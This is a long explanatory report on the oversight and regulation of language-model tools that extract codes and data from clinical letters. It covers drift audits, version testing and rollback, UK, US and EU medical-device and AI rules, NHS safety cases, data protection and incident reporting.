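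Hospitals can audit more values from the fields where errors would do the most harm, and weight the results so that those fields don't distort the overall error rate. They can also pool fields that need the same skill, such as interpreting negation or matching dates to events. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes this kind of monitoring across tasks that share a capability. A failure to recognise negation might show up sooner in the pooled results than in any one field, though pooling would hide a problem confined to a single field.

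Drift can also invalidate the cut-off for accepting fields. When Kotte chose cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 tests. The changes between datasets were severe, since the models got at least 40% of the new items wrong. A method that was given the correct answer for every item, accepted or not, stayed within the limit in all 16 tests, partly by not accepting items when the evidence was too weak. Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change using only the outcomes of accepted items. When hospitals reset a cut-off, they should therefore use both the audit of accepted fields and reviewers' answers on escalated ones.

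### Testing changes before they go live

Hospitals can test changes to a model or prompt with a regression set, a fixed collection of documents with checked answers. Staff run it before every planned change, and on a schedule to detect changes by the provider. Because the documents never change, the set can't detect a new template or a different mix of patients, but comparing its results with the weekly audit helps staff find the cause of a problem. If the audit gets worse but the regression results don't, the cause is probably local. If both get worse, staff should suspect the model or prompt first. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* also recommends distinguishing providers' updates from local changes, because they may need different checks.

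*RADE* (2026) describes comparing two versions by the share of requests on which they produce different types of outcome, such as answering or escalating. This measure detects a new version that escalates less often, but it misses a change from "absent" to "present" because both are answers. Staff therefore also have to compare the extracted values with the reference standard field by field.

One run of each version isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same document. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Ten runs on 500 letters would cost only about €30 at 0.6 cents per document, which is what the MIMIC discharge summaries cost to process.

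After the regression test, the new version can run alongside the old one on live documents without writing to the record. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this kind of trial, followed where appropriate by a limited rollout with stopping criteria set in advance. Staff can compare the two versions by checking only the fields where they differ, because where the values match, both versions are right or both are wrong. Suppose the versions differ on 300 of 10,000 fields, and reviewers find that the old version was right on 120, the new one on 150, and neither on 30. The new version makes 30 fewer errors overall, but 120 of its errors are new, and staff can check whether those involve allergies or smoking status. The comparison doesn't show how many errors the versions share, so the random audit has to continue.

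A newer model can perform worse than the one it replaces. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models scored higher on average but varied widely, and suggests that hospitals freeze the version they use and re-evaluate before upgrading. Hospitals could also keep the old model for documents that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals for identifying such cases. The best signal depended on the task and the pair of models, and many required access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial providers don't offer.

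### Stopping, rolling back and repairing records

Staff should set the thresholds for action before they see a bad result. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. On the chart above, the warning threshold could be 8 errors, which would prompt an immediate audit of another 200 fields, and the stop threshold could be 10, which would end automatic acceptance. With a normal error rate, the count would reach 8 in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. For drug allergies, a single false "no allergies" might justify a stop.

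Stopping the system is also risky, because reviewers who suddenly have to check every field catch a smaller share of the errors. It is safer to stop only the affected fields or letter types if staff can identify them, and to hold less urgent letters until the system is working again.

Rolling back means restoring the last version that passed its tests, including the prompt, schema, rules and cut-offs that went with it. This works after a bad prompt edit or model update, but not after a template change, because the old version also predates the new template. A hospital also can't return to a model that its provider has withdrawn. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers can serve as a fallback, but only if staff have validated it beforehand.

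Rollback prevents new errors but doesn't correct those already in the record. If the error rate rose to 5% two weeks before the alarm, about 800 of the 16,000 fields accepted in that time would be wrong. Finding them requires a log of how the system produced each value. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* recommends recording the model, prompt and schema versions for every run, along with the settings, the documents, the results of checks and any human edits. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of investigators who need to know which version of a note-writing assistant was active during the affected appointments.

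A fault usually begins before the alarm that detects it. To find when it began, staff can look for the last change before errors rose and audit fields stored in the weeks around that change. They can then run a tested version of the system on every affected document and have people check the values that differ from the stored ones, plus a random sample of those that match.

Corrections to extracted data should preserve its history. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* describes storing each correction as a separate change linked to the supporting passage, so that later readers can see the original value, the new value and the reason for the change. Software shouldn't automatically overwrite a field that a clinician has edited since the extraction, because the clinician may have had newer information.

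Staff also have to trace where the wrong values went. Removing a false diabetes code from a GP record doesn't cancel a screening invitation already sent or correct a research dataset exported the week before. A clinician may have copied the diagnosis into a referral letter, and another hospital's software may have extracted it with a genuine quotation from that letter as support.

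## Medical-device, AI and evidence rules in the US, UK and EU

Whether a supplier has to test its software for errors before selling it depends largely on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. Take a tool that reads hospital letters and suggests diagnosis codes to a general practice, where a member of staff accepts or rejects each one. Its status depends on what the supplier sells it to do. The table gives the likely answers in December 2026 for four versions of the tool:

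| What the tool is sold to do | Great Britain | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code conditions that the letter names, for staff to confirm | probably not a device | probably not a device | not a device if only for record-keeping |
| Warn a doctor that a drug in the letter conflicts with another the patient takes | device, probably Class I | not a device if the doctor can check the reasoning | device, Class IIa or higher |
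| Suggest a diagnosis that nobody wrote down | device, Class IIa | not a device if the doctor can check the reasoning | device, Class IIa or higher |
| File codes and order tests with no human check | device | device | device |

In Britain and the EU, suppliers certify their own software if it is in Class I, the lowest-risk class. An independent body must certify products in Class IIa and above.

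### Intended purpose in Great Britain

Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks for that intention in the label, the instructions and the promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. Using software in a clinic or building it on a language model does not make it a device.

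MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) applies this test to nine examples. The guidance covers AI scribes, so it applies to a letter-reading tool only by analogy, but two of its examples are very similar to such a tool, and neither is a device. One turns a consultation into structured data for problem and medication lists, which a clinician then reviews and confirms. The other suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation.

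In the coding example, the product must not deduce a diagnosis from implicit information. A code for polycystic ovary syndrome on the invented note would be within this limit because the clinician wrote "PCOS". But if a letter mentioned metformin and an HbA1c of 60 mmol/mol without naming diabetes, a tool that suggested a diabetes code would be making the diagnosis itself. A language model may well do this even if the supplier never intended it to. MHRA does not treat unintended outputs as automatically changing a product's purpose, but it expects manufacturers to design products that behave as described. A supplier could check this by running the tool on letters that contain suggestive results but no diagnosis, then counting the codes it adds.

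Marketing can also turn a tool into a medical device without any change to the software. In one of the examples, a plain summarising product becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't cancel such a claim.

In Britain, if the tool is a device, its class depends mainly on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". Software does this, and is therefore Class IIa, if it gives a diagnosis by itself, supplies decisive information for one, or comes with claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. Most other software devices are Class I, so a tool that warns about conflicting drugs would probably be Class I.

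### The London tool and the Healthwatch findings

Annie, the software behind the false diabetes entry in London, was registered as Class I. Suppliers declare Class I themselves, so the registration was not evidence that anyone outside the company had tested Annie's accuracy. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan in 2025 that software which manipulates the original text, instead of passively recording it, has a medical-device purpose. He thought several Class I products then in use should be Class IIa. Anima was applying for Class IIa registration at the time.

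A year later, the MHRA's examples put much of this software outside device law. A supplier of a tool like Annie could now argue that it needs no registration, although the examples don't fit it perfectly. In the examples, a clinician reviews the output, whereas non-clinical staff often review Annie's codes, and the codes enter the record unless someone removes them. Neither difference gives the software a medical purpose, but a supplier that relied on the examples would be depending on clinician review that its customers may not have in place.

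The guidance also ended an NHS requirement, noted by the Royal College of Physicians in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* (2026), that suppliers have Class I registration to join the registry of approved scribes. Few products on the wider market seem to have met that standard. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* surveyed 121 scribes and reports that only nine claimed Class I status. The researchers found six of those nine on the MHRA's register.

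In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases. One scribe dropped "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine.

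These cases came from patients, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says the watchdog began its research after patients reported errors to local branches. It then commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, which is a good way to measure opinion but not a scribe's error rate. The errors also matter for letter-reading tools, because a tool could faithfully code a false "demyelination" from a hospital's letter.

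Under the MHRA's guidance, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, while one that only transcribes and summarises falls outside the device rules. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use in England and that none is regulated as a medical device. The second claim is too broad, because a few suppliers had registered theirs as Class I. When a scribe leaves Class I, its manufacturer no longer has the legal duties to keep a technical file, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Patients don't lose an independent test before sale, because Class I never required one. NHS clinical safety standards and data protection law still apply.

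### Proposed changes to the British rules

In May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations that would replace the rules on what manufacturers must do before selling a device. Software would generally stay in Class I, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). The draft would also ban misleading or unsupported claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance. The law firm expected adoption in December 2026 and entry into force in June 2027, subject to Parliament, so the 2002 regulations still apply.

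Critics object that too much software falls in a class that suppliers certify themselves. According to a *Health Service Journal* report reproduced by Patient Safety Learning (2026), a company could deploy a chatbot to treat severe mental illness after self-certifying its safety in the same category as a walking stick.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA set up, shares part of this concern. It published its recommendations in September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it found that self-declaration leaves regulators with a limited understanding of many products' risks, and that some products may need more oversight before use. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device, a classification system that addresses the weaknesses of Class I, and fines for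 manufacturers who break the rules. The UK government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published in October, accepts all 44 recommendations.

The draft regulations and the Commission therefore differ on how to regulate Class I software. A supplier planning for 2027 could reasonably expect to certify its own tool at first and face stricter requirements later.

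### American exclusions for records, billing and decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Three of the exclusions, now in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, could cover the letter tool. Which one applies depends on what the codes are for.

If a clinic needs the codes for billing, the tool counts as administrative support, which includes processing claims and billing information. If the codes go into the patient's record, the relevant exclusion covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. This exclusion applies only if health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records, and the software is part of a certified record system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said it doesn't intend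 to enforce the certification condition if the software meets the others.

The record-keeping exclusion does not cover software intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. Turning the words "type 2 diabetes" into a code looks like converting a format, while inferring diabetes from a blood test looks like analysis. The statute doesn't mention language models, and a model may do both in the same output, so a cautious supplier would ask the FDA before relying on this exclusion.

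The third exclusion is for decision support. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument. A scanned letter is not a medical image in this sense, but an ECG trace printed in the letter is a signal that the tool must leave alone.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
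- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last two conditions are hard to meet in practices where receptionists or coders process the letters. The exclusion covers recommendations to health professionals, so it would not cover a tool that suggested new diagnoses to a receptionist. When the letter names a condition, a quotation from it gives a doctor a good basis for checking. When the model infers a diagnosis, it can write an explanation, but that explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

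The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the revised version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Both versions recommend that the software describe its logic and the data behind it, and flag missing or unexpected inputs to the user. A page the scanner could not read would be a missing input for the letter tool.

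The FDA is also considering rules specific to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that this paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper proposes basing requirements on a device's clinical significance and autonomy. It also suggests testing these devices roughly as medical schools test doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The FDA has little experience to draw on, because no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the paper in September. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the existing exclusions and guidance still determine the letter tool's status.

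### Predetermined change control plans

Suppliers of language-model software have to replace their models regularly, and a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. If the FDA has accepted a supplier's predetermined change control plan, the supplier can make the changes described in it without a new submission. The plan describes the changes the supplier expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks each could bring. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*.

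Suppose the letter tool suggests unwritten diagnoses and the FDA has authorised it as a device. Its plan might allow the supplier to switch to a newer model if that model finds at least as many of the diagnoses in 2,000 test letters and adds no more false ones. If the new model adds more false diagnoses, the supplier can't release it under the plan, which could be a serious problem if the old model is about to be withdrawn. The FDA aims to complete an ordinary clearance in 90 days, not counting time the supplier spends answering questions, and some developers give less notice than that before retiring a model. A supplier should therefore include a fallback model in the plan from the start.

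The British draft regulations include similar plans, which would have to be accepted by an approved body (an independent organisation that certifies devices). The plans would mainly help suppliers of software in Class IIa and above, since Class I suppliers do not need an approved body to certify their changes.

Change control plans don't apply to software that isn't a medical device, so the supplier can switch models at any time, and the practice may find out only when it notices different errors. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, therefore advises NHS organisations to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's model.

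### The EU's classification rule and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but differs from Britain's rules mainly in how it classifies software. Under Rule 11, software is at least Class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software devices that fit neither these descriptions nor the separate ones for monitoring are Class I.

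Software that warns a doctor about conflicting drugs provides information for treatment decisions, so it is at least Class IIa in the EU. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and contraindications is a device, even though it does not act on the body. A supplier has a good argument that a tool which only converts a named diagnosis into a code for the record isn't a device, because European guidance treats systems that replace a paper file as non-devices. The same guidance treats modules that add information for diagnosis or treatment as devices. The supplier's argument would fail if it advertised the codes as a way to help doctors choose treatments.

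Rule 11 also applies in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU's device rules, so a tool that is Class I in Great Britain could be Class IIa there. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving some software down to Class I, which may narrow the difference. The existing rule stands unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

The regulation has applied since May 2021. Some software that was Class I under the previous directive can stay on the market until the end of 2028 without the certificate that Rule 11 now requires, if it met certain deadlines and its maker doesn't change it significantly. A tool designed around a recent language model can't use that extension.

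The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI on top of the device rules. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent body to assess it. In practice, this covers a tool that extracts data from clinical letters if it is in Class IIa or above, but not if it is in Class I. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare. The list does not include suggesting codes for a GP's records.

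Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk tool needs risk management, suitable training and test data, automatic logs, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The supplier must also design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals and practices must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Whether a receptionist would qualify depends on the decisions they would have to make when using the tool.

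Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council have since agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). A supplier should check that the amendment has appeared in the EU's Official Journal before planning around the later date. Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the one inside the letter tool, began in August 2025.

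### Extracted data in drug applications

Device law doesn't usually cover software that extracts data only for research, but the FDA still examines the data if a company uses them to support a drug application. For example, a company might give a new cancer drug to everyone in a trial and compare them with past patients whose progression dates a language model extracted from hospital notes. Errors in those dates could then affect whether the FDA approves the drug.

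In its guidance on health records and insurance claims, finalised in July 2024, the FDA asks a company to justify its data source and define each variable in advance. For cancer progression, the company would have to specify what counts as worsening and which evidence in the notes establishes it. The FDA doesn't endorse any particular technology, but if the company uses AI to extract data from free text, its protocol should describe the algorithm's assumptions and settings, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised it, and how the company validated it.

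Whether a variable is validated for every patient or only for a sample, the FDA wants to know how errors could affect the study's result, including whether they are more common in one treatment group. Errors can bias the result even when the model's F1 is high. Suppose a study compares trial patients taking a drug with past patients, and 60% of each group gets worse within a year. Trial staff scan patients on a fixed schedule and detect every case, while the model finds 90% of the cases among past patients, with no false positives. The data will show progression in 60% of trial patients but only 54% of past patients, so a drug with no effect will look harmful. If the model instead mistook past patients' old findings for new growth, the drug could look beneficial.

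A second document, published in draft in January 2025, sets out how a company should show that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
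7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model's output influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. If extracted dates are the only evidence of when past patients got worse, the model's influence is high. If abstractors separately read every record and the model only points them to relevant notes, its influence is much lower, though they could still overlook notes it missed. If the evidence supporting the model is inadequate, the company can collect more of it, add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, change the model, or abandon that use. The company also has to plan for changes to the model during the study. A new version might date progression a week earlier on average, which would matter if the company had used the old version for half of the patients.

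Flatiron's VALID framework covers much of what the FDA asks for. But a company can't rely on Flatiron's published scores alone, because the guidance concerns a particular question, population and role. In separate guidance from 2023, the FDA asks companies to ensure that inspectors can see the source records when necessary, for example to check a date of progression against the original notes.

### Whether human review should lower a tool's risk class

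The MHRA's examples of non-devices all involve a clinician who reviews the output. After the London incident, the practice's representative pointed out that a person reviews every document. Regulators, suppliers and doctors disagree about how much importance to give human review.

**The case for a lower class.** A code that needs someone's approval can do less harm than one that automatically triggers a test or a prescription, because the person can reject it. In many practices, a person would otherwise have done the coding alone, also with mistakes. Requiring independent certification for every tool that saves typing would cost money and delay useful products, while practices kept coding by hand. techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a trade association's position statement, welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on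 FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. On both measures, there is a strong case for regulating a tool that copies a named diagnosis into a coding queue more lightly than one that orders tests.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that AI scribes are "inference machines", because they select what is important enough to include, and a reader of the summary doesn't see what they left out. It also warns that when an unregulated tool makes a mistake, more of the responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. In the BMJ's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates similarly object that the MHRA's decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. In their joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA confirm that users remain responsible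 for checking the output, and ask hospital boards to consider the risk of automation bias.

Industry and health professionals also differed over human oversight in their evidence to the National Commission. According to the summary published by Patient Safety Learning, companies supported keeping a "human in the loop", while professionals warned that people might rely too heavily on the AI. These positions are compatible, because human review can reduce harm, but how much it does depends on how well people do it.

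A supplier could truthfully describe a tool as subject to human review however many of its errors the reviewers correct. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its codes wrong. If reviewers correct 82% of the errors, as doctors in the emergency department trial did with invented statements, 0.36% of the codes in the record are still wrong. If they correct 27%, as the same doctors did with abbreviations, 1.46% are still wrong, about four times as many.

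Suppliers also have a conflict of interest, because they sell these tools largely on the time saved, and the easiest way for staff to save time is to check less carefully. If a practice processes 50% more letters with the same staff, a regulator shouldn't assume that they read each letter as closely as before.

The legal effect of clinician review differs between the UK, the US and the EU. In the UK, review helps keep a coding tool outside device law. The US exclusion for decision-support software is stricter, because the professional must be able to check the reasons for a result and not merely approve it. In the EU, review does not lower a tool's risk class under Rule 11, because the rule is already written for software that provides information for a person's decisions. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk tools in addition to other safeguards.

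The American and European approaches are more convincing on this point. Review should lower a tool's class only if the supplier can show that the review works when done by the staff who will do it in practice, at the speed the supplier advertises. Planting errors and counting how many the staff catch would provide that evidence.

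## Safety cases, patient data and incident reporting in hospitals and practices

A tool that reads clinical letters can need a safety case before an English GP practice uses it, even if medical device law doesn't cover it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The NHS standard DCB0129 requires one from the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation that installs it.

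### England's clinical safety standards

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England calls them mandatory, but health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" them, according to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This leaves room to depart from them for a good reason. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require full compliance and to bind IT suppliers directly. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Suppliers already have a commercial reason to comply, because NHS buyers routinely check for DCB0129, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

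A named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, oversees the safety work. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists the officer's tasks, which include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence shows a risk is under control, and reviewing the safety case and hazard log. The hazard log records each way the system could harm a patient, with its causes, controls and remaining risk.

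Staff rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. The NHS severity scale depends on how bad the harm is and how many patients it affects:

| Harm | One patient | Several patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inconvenience, or a minor injury with quick recovery | minor | significant |
| Minor injury with slow recovery | significant | considerable |
| Severe injury with quick recovery | considerable | major |
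| Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | major | catastrophic |

Likelihood runs from very low to very high. A grid combines the two ratings into a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). A score of 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 3 only if further reduction is impractical.

### One hazard: a false diabetes code

The London patient suffered only worry and inconvenience, which rates as minor, but a hazard log also has to cover other harm that could plausibly occur. A clinician who trusted a false diabetes code might prescribe a drug that lowers blood glucose, and the patient could collapse. If the patient recovered quickly, the severity would be "considerable".

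Suppose a practice receives 20,000 letters a year, and without any controls the tool would file a false diabetes code from 40 of them. Ten of these codes come from blank or unreadable pages, and 30 from real words that the model misread, such as a father's diagnosis. Searching the letter for the supporting quotation stops the first ten. Staff correct 70% of the other 30, so nine remain. Each week, a clinician checks every new diabetes code in a patient with no blood test to support it, and over the year this finds six of the nine, leaving three false codes.

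The safety case has to support each step of that calculation:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| Blank and unreadable pages produce no codes | tests with blank, damaged and one-line letters, repeated after every update |
| Each code has a quotation from the letter | logs showing that the search ran on every code and excluded the model's instructions |
| Staff correct 70% of misread diagnoses | planted errors of this kind, checked by the practice's own staff at their usual speed |
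| An interrupted reviewer cannot file a code by accident | a demonstration on the installed version |
| The weekly check finds two-thirds of the rest | a comparison of a random sample of new diabetes codes with the original letters |
| Few of the remaining codes lead to treatment | follow-up of earlier false codes |

If the planted errors showed that staff corrected only a quarter of the misread diagnoses, seven or eight false codes a year would remain instead of three.

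The supplier can provide most of the evidence for the quotation search and the handling of blank pages, but only the practice can measure how well its own staff review letters. If the supplier's safety case is based on a clinician reviewing each letter and the practice gives that job to receptionists, the supplier's conclusion doesn't apply there.

The final score also depends on two choices that the evidence doesn't settle. The first is whether to rate likelihood per letter or per year. Three codes in 20,000 letters is a very low rate per letter, but the practice should expect it to happen every year. The second is how many patients the hazard affects. If the practice counts one patient at a time, cutting the likelihood from medium to low reduces the score from 3 to 2. If it assumes that one fault could harm several patients, the severity is "major" and the same cut leaves the score at 3.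 Assuming several patients is safer for software, because a model that misreads one template will probably misread it in every letter that uses it.

### Grading errors in AI-written notes

The best-known attempt to apply such ratings to language models is the 2025 framework by Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells software for writing clinical notes. The framework covers summaries of consultations, not extracted fields. The team ran 18 experiments, most of them with GPT-4, on sets of 25 transcripts, mainly from mock GP consultations. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

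| | Invented content | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that invented content is more likely than omissions to harm patients. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that they produced more than three times as many major errors. A practice that planned its controls around invented diagnoses would therefore be addressing the smaller source of major errors.

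The percentages average good and bad set-ups, so they don't give the error rate of any one product. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it. This produced 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 for a structured prompt that skipped the list. In four other experiments, the team prompted the model for JSON, as an extraction system would. Major omissions fell from 61 to none as the team revised this prompt, but it tested the revisions on the same set of consultations, so the result may not hold on new ones.

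The framework also defines its likelihood ratings as percentage ranges. "Very low" means less than 1% and "medium" means 10% to 60%, so an error rated "medium" could become five times as common and keep the same rating. Twenty-five notes are too few to justify a rating of "very low", since ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 notes without the error.

### American guidance for hospitals

In the United States, the main guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025), published by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It covers clinical, documentation and coding tools, whether or not they are medical devices. It recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, test tools on local data, monitor them, train staff and report safety events.

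The guidance recommends frequent checks on tools that inform clinical decisions, and only periodic checks on those that help with documentation. Extraction software can look like a documentation tool and still affect care, as happened with the diabetes code. A hospital should therefore decide how often to check each field based on how it is used after extraction.

Compliance is voluntary. In 2026, CHAI published playbooks and the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the same principles. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certificate covers the organisation and does not validate any product. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn one.

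The American guidance is stronger on organisation-wide management than the English standards, which require a specific safety argument for each system. A hospital could have a good AI committee and still not know how often its letter tool adds false diagnoses. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a plan for each tool that is the closest American equivalent to a hazard log. The plan records known risks with their severity and likelihood, the measures against them, and the people responsible. It also describes how staff will work if they have to switch the tool off, which matters to a practice that no longer has enough trained coders.

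### Hosted and local models

A hospital that uses a hosted model sends patients' documents to another company's computers. Running a model locally keeps the documents on the hospital's own computers, which removes one route by which data can leak, and it lets the hospital decide when to change versions. But the hospital then has to secure and maintain the system itself, and a model small enough to run there may make more mistakes. Data protection law still applies, and a supplier with remote access to the machine can still see patient data.

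The main UK law on patient data is the UK GDPR. A hospital or practice is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a processor acting on its instructions. Their contract must limit the supplier to those instructions, require security and confidentiality, allow audits, and provide for the return or deletion of data when the service ends. If the supplier's software calls a model run by another company, that company is a processor too, and the controller must have authorised its use. A supplier that trains its own models on patients' letters is using them for its own purposes and needs a separate legal basis. The controller must assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, as it usually will when AI extracts data from patients' letters.

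The American equivalent is a business associate agreement under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It sets out what the supplier may do with patient data and requires the supplier to protect the data, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend adding a right to audit the supplier and a ban on re-identifying patients in anonymised data. They also suggest terms on who may use the model's outputs and local performance data. A hospital needs those terms to compare an old model with its replacement.

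#### Deleting data and keeping logs

Privacy is easiest to protect if the supplier deletes each letter as soon as the model has read it, but investigating an error may require the letter, the model version, the original output and the reviewer's changes, sometimes years later. In England, patients usually have three years from when they learned of an injury to bring a personal injury claim, so a log that the supplier deletes after 30 days would be unavailable for a claim brought near the end of that period.

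The two aims conflict less if the practice keeps the log itself. The supplier can delete its copy of the text once the practice has stored the output, the version numbers and a link to the letter already in the patient's record. This avoids a second archive of letters, though the link is useful only while the practice keeps the original scan. The contract should also require the supplier to hand over any logs it holds before deleting them when the service ends.

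UK law sets no single retention period for such logs. The practice has to choose a period it can justify, restrict who can read the logs, and delete them when the period ends. Patients' right to have data erased is limited where a health service needs the data to provide care, so a practice won't usually have to delete the history of a code if a patient asks.

### Reporting an error

In England, staff can report an incident or near miss through the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the software is a medical device, they can also report it to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The practice should tell the supplier too, since other practices may have the same fault. In the United States, a hospital can record the event internally and send details to a Patient Safety Organization, a body that collects confidential reports from many hospitals. Federal law generally keeps those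 reports out of lawsuits. The hospital can also report faults in regulated devices to the FDA.

All of these routes depend on someone realising that software was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that patients, who often notice safety problems first, usually can't see the AI tools used in their care, and that staff may not know which of their programs use AI. Frequent updates also make faults harder to trace. In London, the false entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Without that label, it would have looked like a doctor's mistake. Software should therefore attach its name and version to every code it files, and keep that label after a person approves the code.

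Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its existing incident form. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the cause, severity and potential for harm, even when nobody was harmed. Dashboards then show trends by tool and location. The flag adds little work for the person reporting, but it only captures errors that someone has noticed, so it complements random audits of accepted fields.

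Reports also have to reach whoever maintains the hazard log. NHS England says that participants in focus groups for the review of the English standards felt that digital safety and general patient safety work were sometimes disconnected. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) recommends national reporting of clinical risks from digital systems, and sharing the findings between hospitals and suppliers. That would help most with rare faults, such as a strange diabetes code that a practice sees once a year and probably blames on human error. A supplier that hears of 200 such cases can look for the cause.

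### Finding and correcting a false entry

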